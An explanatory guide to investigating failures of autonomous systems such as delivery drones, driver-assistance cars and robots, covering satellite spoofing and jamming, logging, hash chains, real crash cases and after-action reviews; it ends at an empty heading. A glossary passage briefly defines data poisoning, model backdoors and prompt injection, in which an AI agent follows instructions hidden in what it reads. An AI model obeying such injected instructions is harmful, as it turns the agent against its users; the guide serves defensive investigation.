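# Investigating failures of fielded autonomous systems: telling faults from adversary manipulation and changed conditions

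## What an investigation of a field failure has to decide

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, some weapons and AI software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks for a user). Such a system is fielded once it has left testing and entered real use. The cause of a failure in the field is often hard to identify because a defect, an opponent's interference and unfamiliar surroundings can all produce the same behaviour. Investigators have to determine which of these was responsible before anyone can choose a repair.

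### One crash, several explanations

In an invented case, a company flies 400 identical delivery drones. While one of them is carrying a parcel down a street of office towers, its recorded position shifts 30 metres east over twenty seconds. The flight software treats this as a real drift, steers west to correct it, and flies the drone into a wall. The log from the wreck contains a valid satellite fix at every moment, and the motors did what the software commanded.

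For satellite navigation, 30 metres is a small slip. Each satellite in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS, of which GPS is the best known) broadcasts a known code. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until the two line up. The delay, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the distance to the satellite, and several such distances give a position. Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*, write the distance error that reflections cause as

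error = c × T × ε

where c is the speed of light, T is the duration of one element ("chip") of the code, and ε is the misalignment in chips. With a chip of one microsecond, a misalignment of a tenth of a chip gives 300,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 30 metres. Anything that shifts the alignment by that much on a few satellites can move the reported position by a similar amount.

Buildings can cause errors in a drone's satellite positioning even when no part has broken and nobody has interfered. On a street with tall buildings on both sides, a tower may block the direct signal from a satellite while a reflection off the opposite façade still gets through. The reflected path is longer, so the measured distance to the satellite is too long. If the direct signal and the reflection arrive together, the measured distance can be too long or too short, and the error can change quickly as the drone moves.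 *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*, from the Finnish communications regulator Traficom, lists shadowed areas as the most frequent cause of position errors in phones and smartwatches.

A person with a transmitter can also mislead a satellite navigation receiver. In the cruder attacks that *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists, the attacker broadcasts fake satellite signals. In a more careful version, the attacker's equipment tracks the real satellites, aligns a counterfeit code with the genuine one, and then draws the receiver away from the genuine code.

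The receiver may also be broken. A firmware error that mistimes the signals of some satellites, or a damaged antenna that favours reflections over direct signals, could produce the same slide in the log.

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) shows most clearly how similar these traces are. It describes a reflection and a counterfeit with the same formula, as an extra copy of the true signal with its own strength, delay and phase. Strength usually separates the two, since an echo is weaker than a direct signal with a clear path. Where buildings weaken the direct signal by 50 decibels or more (a factor of 100,000), the echo can be stronger than the direct signal, and Wesson and colleagues concede that nobody can then reliably tell a reflection from low-power spoofing. Their detector is for use away from such heavy shadowing, which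 rules out much of the drone's street. It sorts signals into clean, reflected, spoofed and jammed, with no category for a broken receiver, so a defect would have to be classed as one of those four.

### Naming the explanations

A fault is a defect or breakdown in hardware, software, training or design that nobody caused on purpose. Adversary manipulation is deliberate action by an opponent to make the system fail, through its sensors, data, commands, software or training. Changed operating conditions are differences between the conditions the system was built for and those it met, where nobody created the differences to defeat it. Investigators also have to consider what operators did or failed to do, because people still launch, supervise and sometimes take over these systems.

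*Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faults, which follow the laws of physics, from attacks, which an intelligent opponent designs and which need not imitate any pattern of wear. This distinction helps, although an opponent can try to make an attack look like wear. The technical literature also sometimes uses "fault" more broadly. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how machines under computer control fail and recover, uses it for any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, including deviations caused by attacks.

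Manipulation takes several forms:

- **Spoofing** feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real.
- **Jamming** drowns the signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. A jammed drone typically has no position, whereas a spoofed one has a wrong position and no reason to doubt it.
- **Data poisoning** plants material in the training data of a machine-learning model so that the model learns something harmful.
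- **A backdoor** is a hidden rule in a model that changes its behaviour when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. Poisoning is one way to install it.
- **Prompt injection** hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, a web page or an email for instance, and the agent then follows them.

Two more terms, distribution shift and operational design domain, help describe changed conditions. Distribution shift is a change after training in the statistical properties of a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answers. For example, a vision model trained on summer roads faces distribution shift when it first snows. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the maker intends a system to work. British law has a close parallel. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whether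 a car counts as self-driving depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel.

The difference between manipulation and changed conditions depends on somebody's purpose, which a log rarely records. In May 2026 a small medical plane crashed in New Mexico, killing four people. The plane had a crew, but any drone could meet the same navigation problem. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reported that the US military was jamming GPS throughout the area at the time and that the pilots had received a warning to expect it. The jamming was deliberate, but nothing suggests that anyone aimed it at the plane, so it counts as a changed condition under the definitions above. Whether the jamming caused the crash is a separate question, which federal investigators do not expect to answer until 2027.

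An adversary's purpose can stay unclear even when its target is obvious. Two months earlier, Ukrainian strike drones aimed at Russian ports had come down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Russian interference was the likely cause, but Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) left open whether Russia was steering the drones into NATO territory or protecting its ports. Either would be adversary manipulation of the drones, but only deliberate steering would be an act against the countries where they landed. It is therefore useful to record the mechanism (a false or missing signal) separately from any judgement about intent.

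### Why the causes combine

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same failure. Suppose that someone did spoof the delivery drone. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that authenticated satellite signals, which carry a cryptographic proof of origin, remain largely unavailable to civilian operators, so the drone had no such proof to check. Its software also accepted a 30-metre slide without comparing it with the drone's own motion sensors. In that case, an attacker caused the crash and a design weakness let the attack work, so a finding that includes only one of them is incomplete.

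Weather can combine with jamming to send a drone off course. Finnish authorities investigated four Ukrainian military drones, all carrying explosives, that came down in Finland in March and April 2026. Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports that they blamed the combination of strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather, particularly wind. Military Times observed that the length of such missions, up to 1,000 kilometres, can also magnify minor navigational errors.

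Operator action can contribute to a failure just as easily. DroneDJ's *UK investigation reveals how police operator ‘lost’ a $7K Parrot drone* (2021) describes a night search over an Oxfordshire quarry. The pilot noticed mist, lost track of which way the drone was facing, and pressed "return to home". The drone had never acquired a GPS signal, so it had no record of where home was. Two minutes after the pilot first pressed the button, the controller lost contact, and wind carried the drone more than three miles. It would still have responded to manual control, but the log contained no manual input after the first attempt to bring it home. The pilot had 3.5 hours of flying experience. The police force reasonably responded with retraining, but one could equally ask why a drone with no home position offers a return-to-home button at all. The manufacturer said that its app would have displayed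 a "no GPS signal" alert, and that it expects people either not to fly in that state or to fly with extreme caution.

### What a wrong answer costs

If the company classifies a spoofing attack as a fault, it replaces one receiver and returns the drone to service. The other 399 drones still accept the same false signal, and the attacker has learned that the method works. Some attackers try to cause this mistake. Bulusu describes how Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back to the operators while it drove the rotors to destructive speeds. Staff who trusted their screens would have seen normal readings while centrifuges kept breaking, as they might with a defective batch.

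The opposite error is to blame a fault on an adversary, which leaves the defect in place and adds a false accusation. On 10 November 2011, an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that an intruder using a Russian internet address had switched a water utility's control system on and off until a pump burned out. The US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, sent people to the site, interviewed staff and examined the logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), issued on 23 November, stated that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. By then the press had been reporting the alleged attack for days, and the team was still working out why the pump had failed.

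When a weapon fails, blaming an adversary can be more dangerous than the defect itself. In September 2025, the roof of a house in the Polish village of Wyryki was wrecked during an incursion by around 20 drones. TRT World's *Polish missile or Russian drone?* reports that suspicion fell at first on debris from a Russian drone, and that the damage supplied some of the most dramatic pictures of an episode that raised tension between Moscow and NATO. A year later, according to TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa*, prosecutors announced that the house had been hit by accident by a Sidewinder air-to-air missile, fired by an allied F-35 sent up against the drones. Poland's prime minister had argued in the meantime that Russia was responsible whatever hit the house, because the drones had started the incident. That is a defensible political position, but it doesn't explain why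 the missile hit the house. Blaming the wrong party is a serious risk because NATO's treaty provides for consultation when a member feels threatened (Article 4) and treats an attack on one member as an attack on all (Article 5). *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Romania's foreign minister raised Article 4 in May 2026 after a Russian drone wounded two civilians.

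If investigators classify a changed environment as a fault or an attack, the company will make the wrong repair. If signal reflections from the towers threw off the delivery drone's position fix, a new receiver of the same model will make the same error at the same corner. Spoofing alarms may make things worse if they go off on every street with tall buildings and the staff learn to ignore them. The company needs a different route, a second way of fixing position, or a narrower operational design domain.

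Sometimes the evidence supports no answer, and investigators have to say so. One of the drones of March 2026 struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station. The head of the Estonian security service confirmed at the time that it was Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case in October because the surviving parts were too badly damaged to establish the drone's origin reliably. They found no grounds to believe that anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia, and they left room to reopen the investigation.

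### Learning and blame

The crash of the delivery drone could lead to three separate inquiries. The fleet's operators will hold their own, which many organisations call an after-action review. It is a structured discussion of what the team intended, what happened, why, and what to change. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point out that most investigations in airlines and hospitals are local ones like this. They take days or weeks, cover near misses as well as accidents, and usually stay within the organisation. The drone company could change its routes after such a review, but it could not examine the regulator that approved them.

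A safety investigation by an outside body may take months or years. Its only purpose is prevention, and Winfield and colleagues say it should establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence.

A legal inquiry determines whether someone broke the law or owes compensation, and it can stop once it has an answer. In the Wyryki case, the prosecutors found that the commander and pilots had acted within their lawful powers and committed no crime, so they closed the case. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* reports that the prosecutors' spokesman, when asked whether the missile had missed or malfunctioned, replied that the explanation might be in the classified part of the decision. An engineer responsible for the remaining missiles would mainly want to know which it was. Legal inquiries sometimes publish a technical cause. Finnish police opened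 one of the stray-drone cases as "grossly negligent endangerment", according to the German broadcaster DW, and the authorities reported the jamming and the wind even though the prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability.

International rules keep aviation safety investigations separate from legal proceedings. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, adds that any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. This matters because investigators depend on what pilots, mechanics and managers tell them, and people who expect punishment say less. Winfield and colleagues describe airlines and hospitals applying the same rule internally, with safety teams whose information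 stays out of disciplinary files. Blame also tends to fall on the person closest to the accident. Winfield and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator blamed for an accident that was not entirely in their control, a description that comes close to fitting the Oxfordshire pilot.

One drawback of separating safety investigations from decisions about blame is that a court or an injured person may want evidence that investigators hold in confidence. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for this separation in incidents involving self-driving vehicles. It creates inspectors who try to determine what caused an incident "but not to determine blame or liability". The inspectors can require police to let them interview a witness first, even one suspected of an offence. Anyone who without authority discloses information the inspectors collect faces up to two years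 in prison. The inspectors' reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but may not express an opinion on it. Ministers can make regulations on whether courts may admit the reports as evidence. The official text has marked the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

Adversary manipulation makes this division of labour harder to maintain, because an attack by definition has a culprit, but it can still work. A safety investigator can establish that a counterfeit signal moved the delivery drone and that its software had no check against such signals, and the company can act on those findings at once. Finding the sender is a job for the police or an intelligence service, and may take far longer.

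## Recording and preserving the evidence

An investigator can show that a counterfeit navigation signal diverted a delivery drone only if the drone recorded measurements that show traces of it. A reflected signal could have produced the same log of valid positions, so someone has to decide before the first flight to store more than the position.

### What to record before a failure

| Record | In the delivery drone | What it helps to test |
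|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Distance and signal strength for each satellite, motion-sensor readings, camera frames | Whether the input was already wrong; whether weather or buildings differed from what the design assumed |
| Internal estimates | The position and speed that the software calculated, with their error margins | Whether a design weakness let a bad input through |
| Commands | Motor settings, with the measured response | A motor fault, if the response does not match the command |
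| Control mode | Autopilot, manual or return-to-home; which safety functions were on | Operator action; use outside the operational design domain |
| Operator inputs | Stick movements, button presses, radio commands and their origin | Operator error; an intruder on the control link |
| Software and model version | Fingerprints of the firmware, settings and model weights | A defect that came with an update; unauthorised changes; a backdoor |
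| Radio conditions | Noise in the satellite band, receiver gain, link quality | Jamming and some spoofing; a damaged antenna |

The first two rows are most useful together. If the motion sensors imply that the drone stayed over the middle of the street while the satellite fix moved 30 metres east, the gap between prediction and measurement (the residual) shows when the trouble began. The records also need a common clock. A spoofer can shift satellite time too, so the log should not rely on it alone and should include a counter from the drone's own electronics.

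Storage limits how much raw data a drone can keep. A receiver that samples the satellite band 4 million times a second, at 2 bytes a sample, produces 8 megabytes a second, or 9.6 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. An ordinary log of the same flight, at 50 kilobytes a second, takes up 60 megabytes. As a compromise, the drone could keep only the last minute of raw samples (480 megabytes) in a loop and save it on impact, which would cover the whole twenty-second slide. RVPlayer, a research tool for replaying accidents, instead adapts how much it logs.

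### The recorders in use

PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source flight-control programs, write detailed logs to a memory card. By default, PX4 starts a log when the operator arms the motors and closes it when they disarm. The file includes the firmware version, the settings, the residuals from the position estimate and, if the receiver supplies them, indicators of radio noise and jamming. It also marks gaps where data was lost because the card wrote too slowly. ArduPilot's log is similar, and its ground-control software usually saves a second, less detailed log of data sent over the radio link. Neither program saves the receiver's raw satellite measurements unless someone turns that option on.

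Cars carry an event data recorder, usually in the module that fires the airbags, that saves speed, braking and pedal position for the few seconds before a crash. US law does not require a recorder but sets the minimum data that an installed one must store. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10, effective 17 January 2025. The rule still does not require recorders to store whether an automated system was driving.

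The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, encountered this gap when investigating two fatal crashes in 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The San Antonio car was travelling at 74.7 mph, so its 5-second crash record covered only the last 167 metres. The car had warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, too early for the record to include either warning. A 20-second record would have included only the second. Investigators learned of the warnings because the car was one of a limited number that Ford had randomly selected to transmit such data.

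The airbag module in the same car recorded that automatic emergency braking was on and that the car never requested braking. The US rule requires neither value. Together they show that the driver had not disabled automatic braking and suggest that the system had not detected the hazard. In March 2026, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to record whether partial automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. NHTSA had planned a first step towards such a rule but dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required recorders to cover safety and accident-avoidance systems in new car models since July 2022, and in all new cars since July 2024.

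UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 but not applied in the United States, covers cars that keep to their lane without constant supervision by the driver. The regulation requires a separate data storage system for automated driving, which logs an entry whenever the automation switches on or off, issues a takeover request, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or severe failure. Each entry is timestamped, and investigators must be able to identify the software version present at the time. They can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the automation was in control at a given second. The entries contain no continuous sensor data, so they are much less useful for finding out why a car failed to brake.

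In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in homes and hospitals. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal state, as a flight data recorder does for an aircraft. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the need with an invented case in which paramedics find a care robot wandering near an elderly woman who has collapsed. The robot should have called for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why it didn't, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. The ethical black box is still a proposal. AI software agents have no crash to trigger a recorder, so they need a running log of what they read and did.

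### The first steps after a failure

The order of the early steps matters, because a well-meant restart can destroy evidence.

1. **Stop the overwriting.** Many recorders reuse their oldest space. Leave a wreck switched off, since starting it may open a new log and delete an old one. If the system is still running, have a specialist copy its working memory before anyone cuts the power. Block remote access, so that no update or deletion command gets through.
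2. **Copy and hash the logs.** Make a complete copy of the storage through a device that prevents writing to the original. Calculate a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the copy, store the original, and work only on duplicates.
3. **Freeze the exact software.** Save the firmware, settings, maps and model weights from the failed machine itself. The version in the company's archive may differ. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, ask the supplier to keep that version. If it updates in flight, save every version it used.
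4. **Collect data from nearby systems.** Other drones on the same street, security cameras, phones and radio-monitoring stations may all have useful records, and some will delete them within days.
5. **Record who handled what.** This record is the chain of custody. A typical entry might read: "14 May, 16:20, memory card from field engineer to laboratory, seal intact, hash matches."

A precautionary software update to the delivery company's other 399 drones could erase the only logs that show whether a second drone encountered the same signal. The company could ground those drones and copy their logs before updating them.

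Mantas and Patsakis (2021), in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, advise drone investigators to treat the aircraft, ground station and radio link as one system. Besides the drone's own storage, evidence may be on a removable card, a second onboard computer, the pilot's phone or the manufacturer's cloud servers. The ground station is worth examining early because it holds most of the flight data and can link the flight to a person. If fire or encryption makes one device unreadable, another may have a copy of its data.

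No one can start preserving evidence until they know about the failure. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

### Making alterations detectable

Changing one character of a file gives it a completely different hash. An investigator who hashes a log on the day of a crash can therefore show a year later that the copy is the same. This hash can't reveal changes made earlier, while the log was still on the drone. A hash chain makes those changes detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the new data and the previous hash.

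A toy version shows how it works. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new reading, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 7 and eastward shifts of 0, 12 and 30 metres, the chain is:

- 7 × 31 + 0 = 217, so the first hash is 217
- 217 × 31 + 12 = 6,739, so the second is 739
- 739 × 31 + 30 = 22,939, so the third is 939

If somebody later changes the 12 to a 2, the second hash becomes 729 and the third becomes 629, which no longer matches the stored 939. Anyone could find a forgery that matches a three-digit hash in minutes, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find one.

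A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards, so some hashes must be kept where the forger cannot change them. If the drone sends its latest hash to the ground station every ten seconds, someone who later recovers the wreck can change or delete at most the last ten seconds of the log undetected. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a method that protects entries made between these transmissions. The device authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Someone who steals the current key cannot recover the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries.

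A hash chain cannot correct bad input. If a spoofer shifts the drone's position by 30 metres, the false position enters the chain like any other reading, and every hash will match.

### A log that contradicted the driver's account

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight past the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible.

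NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states in preliminary findings released on 15 July that the driver had engaged the software, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Investigators needed records of both the control mode and the operator input to establish this. A record of the mode alone would have supported the driver's account and pointed to a software defect.

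The pedal reading does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The 100% reading comes from a sensor, which can fail, so someone has to examine the pedal. A headline in ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction. Investigators can use video from outside the car to independently check its speed and path, but not the pedal reading.

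Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. In its preliminary report, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and described all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. The Next Web therefore overstates the report when it writes that the NTSB found the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. One could still ask whether a car should accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street, whoever is pressing the pedal.

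### When nobody is sure which software was running

comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 21 September 2026 covering an estimated 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars equipped with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that comma.ai's software, openpilot, may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

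comma.ai's driver-assistance software is open source, so owners can install altered versions. In a February 2026 crash in Louisiana, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version modified by third parties. comma.ai's crash report, which Lambert quotes, is more cautious and describes what the device "appears to have been running". NHTSA believes modified software may have contributed to some of the crashes, including at least one that was fatal. It now has to establish which hardware and software were active in each crash.

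Who has to fix the problem depends on where it originated. A defect in comma.ai's original code could affect all 30,000 devices, along with any modified versions that inherited it. If an outside developer introduced the defect, a correction to the official software may never reach the affected cars. The cars may also have met a limit the company had already disclosed. According to Infobae, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control. Five crashes are too few to compare the versions, especially without knowing how far people have driven with each.

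A version number in the log would help only a little, because a modified copy of the software can keep the original number. A hash of the code and model weights, computed at every start and signed by a protected chip, would be better. Owners could still change the software, but investigators would know that they had.

### Missing, locked and false records

A crash can destroy the recorder along with the vehicle. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in 2021, police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Motor1's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report On Texas Tesla Crash That Killed 2* reports that fire destroyed the car's main data storage, but that a home security camera had recorded the owner getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB sent a second, damaged module to its laboratory and reported that October that its staff had repaired and read it. Both front seats were occupied at impact,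 and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. Fitting two recorders in different parts of a vehicle makes such a recovery more likely.

A recorder can also survive a crash and contain nothing useful. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio Ford should have stored camera images and what each sensor had detected ahead, but it had no record of the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photographs and body-camera footage showed the hazard lights flashing afterwards, which indicates that the car still had power. NTSB never found out why the record was missing. In Philadelphia the same type of module worked but saved only 2 seconds from before the crash. Gaps like these can leave regulators without an answer. When NHTSA sorted 956 crashes in its earlier inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, it set aside 131, about one in seven, as indeterminate.

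Even when data exist, encryption may make them unreadable without the manufacturer's help. Ford had to decrypt the BlueCruise records, and it also needed a special tool from a supplier for the driver-monitoring data. NTSB concluded that without that help, neither its staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Drone investigators have similar trouble with the encrypted, proprietary logs of DJI, a large manufacturer. Researchers built an open-source tool, DROP, to read the logs from one DJI model, but Mantas and Patsakis warn that changes to future products may soon make such techniques obsolete.

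Investigators examining a home-built drone may have no manufacturer to consult. Kumar and Kothari (2023), in *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, point out that the satellite receiver often has its own memory, which may contain a record of the route even if the operator turned off the main flight log.

A manufacturer that decodes the evidence may also be responsible for the failure. Investigators can still use its help, which is often the only help available, but take precautions. They can remove the module themselves, hash its contents before handing anything over, watch the decoding, and keep the raw data alongside the decoded version. They can then compare the decoded data with video or data from another recorder.

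Ordinary drone logs are hard to authenticate. PX4 and ArduPilot normally write files that anyone with the memory card and some skill can edit. An attacker can also falsify readings before the system records them, as Stuxnet did when it replayed normal measurements to the centrifuge operators. A hash would reveal edits to the file but not falsified readings. To detect those, investigators need a measurement that the attacker did not control.

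Even a complete and readable log can take a long time to go through. DroPTC, by Silalahi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), sorts the text messages in drone flight logs by the type of problem they describe. One message may contain several sentences, only one of which reports a problem, so the program first splits messages into sentences using rules based on past logs. It then classifies each sentence with a language model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. It also removes duplicates and marks the words that most influenced each classification, so that an analyst can check it. Silalahi and colleagues report that DroPTC improved on earlier methods in performance, trustworthiness and efficiency, and have released it as open source.

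DroPTC needs a decrypted log, and it can classify only messages the drone's software logged. It could help an analyst find a battery warning among thousands of routine messages. In the delivery drone's case, the software treated the false position as valid, so the log may not contain a warning.

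## Running the after-action review and finding the causes

Once the logs are safe, the people who ran the mission can hold their after-action review. The US Army devised the method in the mid-1970s for training exercises, and hospitals, transport services and fire crews have since adapted it. According to the Army's *The Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the review lets soldiers "discover for themselves what happened" and plan how to do better. The format needs some changes when a participant is a machine, and a complicated failure also needs a formal method of tracing causes.

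### The Army's review

The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports* lists five questions: what should have occurred, what did occur, why it occurred, how to reinforce successes and how to remedy deficiencies. Everyone who took part attends, including junior soldiers, because each saw a different part of the event. A facilitator asks open questions and lets the group draw the conclusions. An informal review may take only minutes, while a major formal one can take several hours, and the facilitator prepares for it by collecting data and talking to observers. The Army has issued a new circular, TC 7-0.1, a detailed guide to planning, running and following up reviews, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

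*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the formal agenda for an after-action review. The group starts with ground rules and the training objectives, then goes over the commander's plan and, "when appropriate", the opposing commander's plan. After a summary of events, it discusses the key issues, why each arose and how to improve. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate overall benefit from such reviews.

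In an exercise, the opposing force can tell the group what it tried to do. After a real failure, nobody from the other side attends, so the group can easily discuss the whole event without considering an attack. One remedy is to have a colleague who knows about jamming or computer intrusion take the opponent's place and explain how an attacker could have produced the same log.

The written report usually follows the review's agenda, giving the plan and a summary of events, then taking each issue in turn. An entry for the delivery drone might read: "Observation: the flight software accepted a 30-metre slide in twenty seconds. Discussion: it did not compare the satellite position with the motion sensors. Recommendation: navigation team to add the comparison by 1 July." The recommendation names an owner and a date because it could easily lapse without them.

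### When a participant is a machine

Reviewers can't interview a drone about what it was trying to do, so they must rely on its log, which contains only what an engineer chose to record. They should also record both how the operator planned the flight and how the designer meant the software to behave, since the two may differ and the cause may lie in that difference. The delivery drone, for example, corrected its apparent drift exactly as its designers intended, while its operators expected it to stay clear of walls.

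Soldiers can apply a lesson as soon as the review ends, while a drone keeps flying with the same software until somebody changes it. An AI software agent can answer questions about its own behaviour, but investigators have to check those answers against the record, as they would any other output.

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the review for AI as AAR/AI. In the version that Dodge and colleagues describe, a single assessor goes through an AI agent's decisions with a facilitator, who first explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision or short run of decisions, the assessor predicts what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and suggests changes. The assessor then draws lessons from the whole session. Predicting first makes it harder to decide afterwards that the outcome was obvious. However, the method has no step for considering an opponent's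 plan.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the method helps people find faults. The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI, and assigned each by coin toss to work with or without AAR/AI. Everyone watched an AI agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft II, in which two sides build up troops over as many as 40 rounds. The researchers paused the game at two points and showed a diagram of the agent's reasoning, with the moves it had considered, the positions it predicted and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two new troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for making them could produce just one per round.

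| Average per participant | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The method nearly tripled the share of faults that people found. Khanna and colleagues also write that its users were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities.

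Even with the method, the average participant found only two or three of the ten faults in a two-hour session, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them to make them easier to spot. The AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the review questions. It also didn't test whether people could tell a defect from an attack, since all ten faults were defects in the agent and the participants knew from the start that it would lose.

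### A mock accident with witnesses

Investigators of real accidents usually face several witnesses who disagree. RoboTIPS, a British research project, stages robot accidents with volunteers and asks other volunteers to investigate them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the project ran in February 2024. "Paul", a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and drops a box on his face. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton to push him, which Paul denies. Paul says the box fell suddenly and the exoskeleton stopped him from shielding his face. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

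The two investigators had not seen the accident or the script. They interviewed six people and then read the exoskeleton's ethical black box, which recorded 12 values once a second. At the time of Paul's accident, every value had dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost all power, and the organisers had in fact disconnected it. Without the log, the investigators would have had little reason to prefer Paul's account to his manager's.

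The investigators had low confidence in their account of the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supports Paul, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

A broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros, so the investigators suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The log also can't show why the power failed, because a loose plug and a saboteur pulling the cable would leave the same zeros. Investigators would need to examine the connector and ask who had been near it.

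The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. But they also saw a risk in this, because a log is persuasive yet records only part of what happened. As a compromise, investigators can let each witness give a free account, then read the log, then ask the witnesses about any contradictions. The exercise was a single trial, and its lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's framework for investigating robot accidents, so it is better evidence that the procedure is workable than that it finds the right answer.

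### A timeline of the Tornado shootdown

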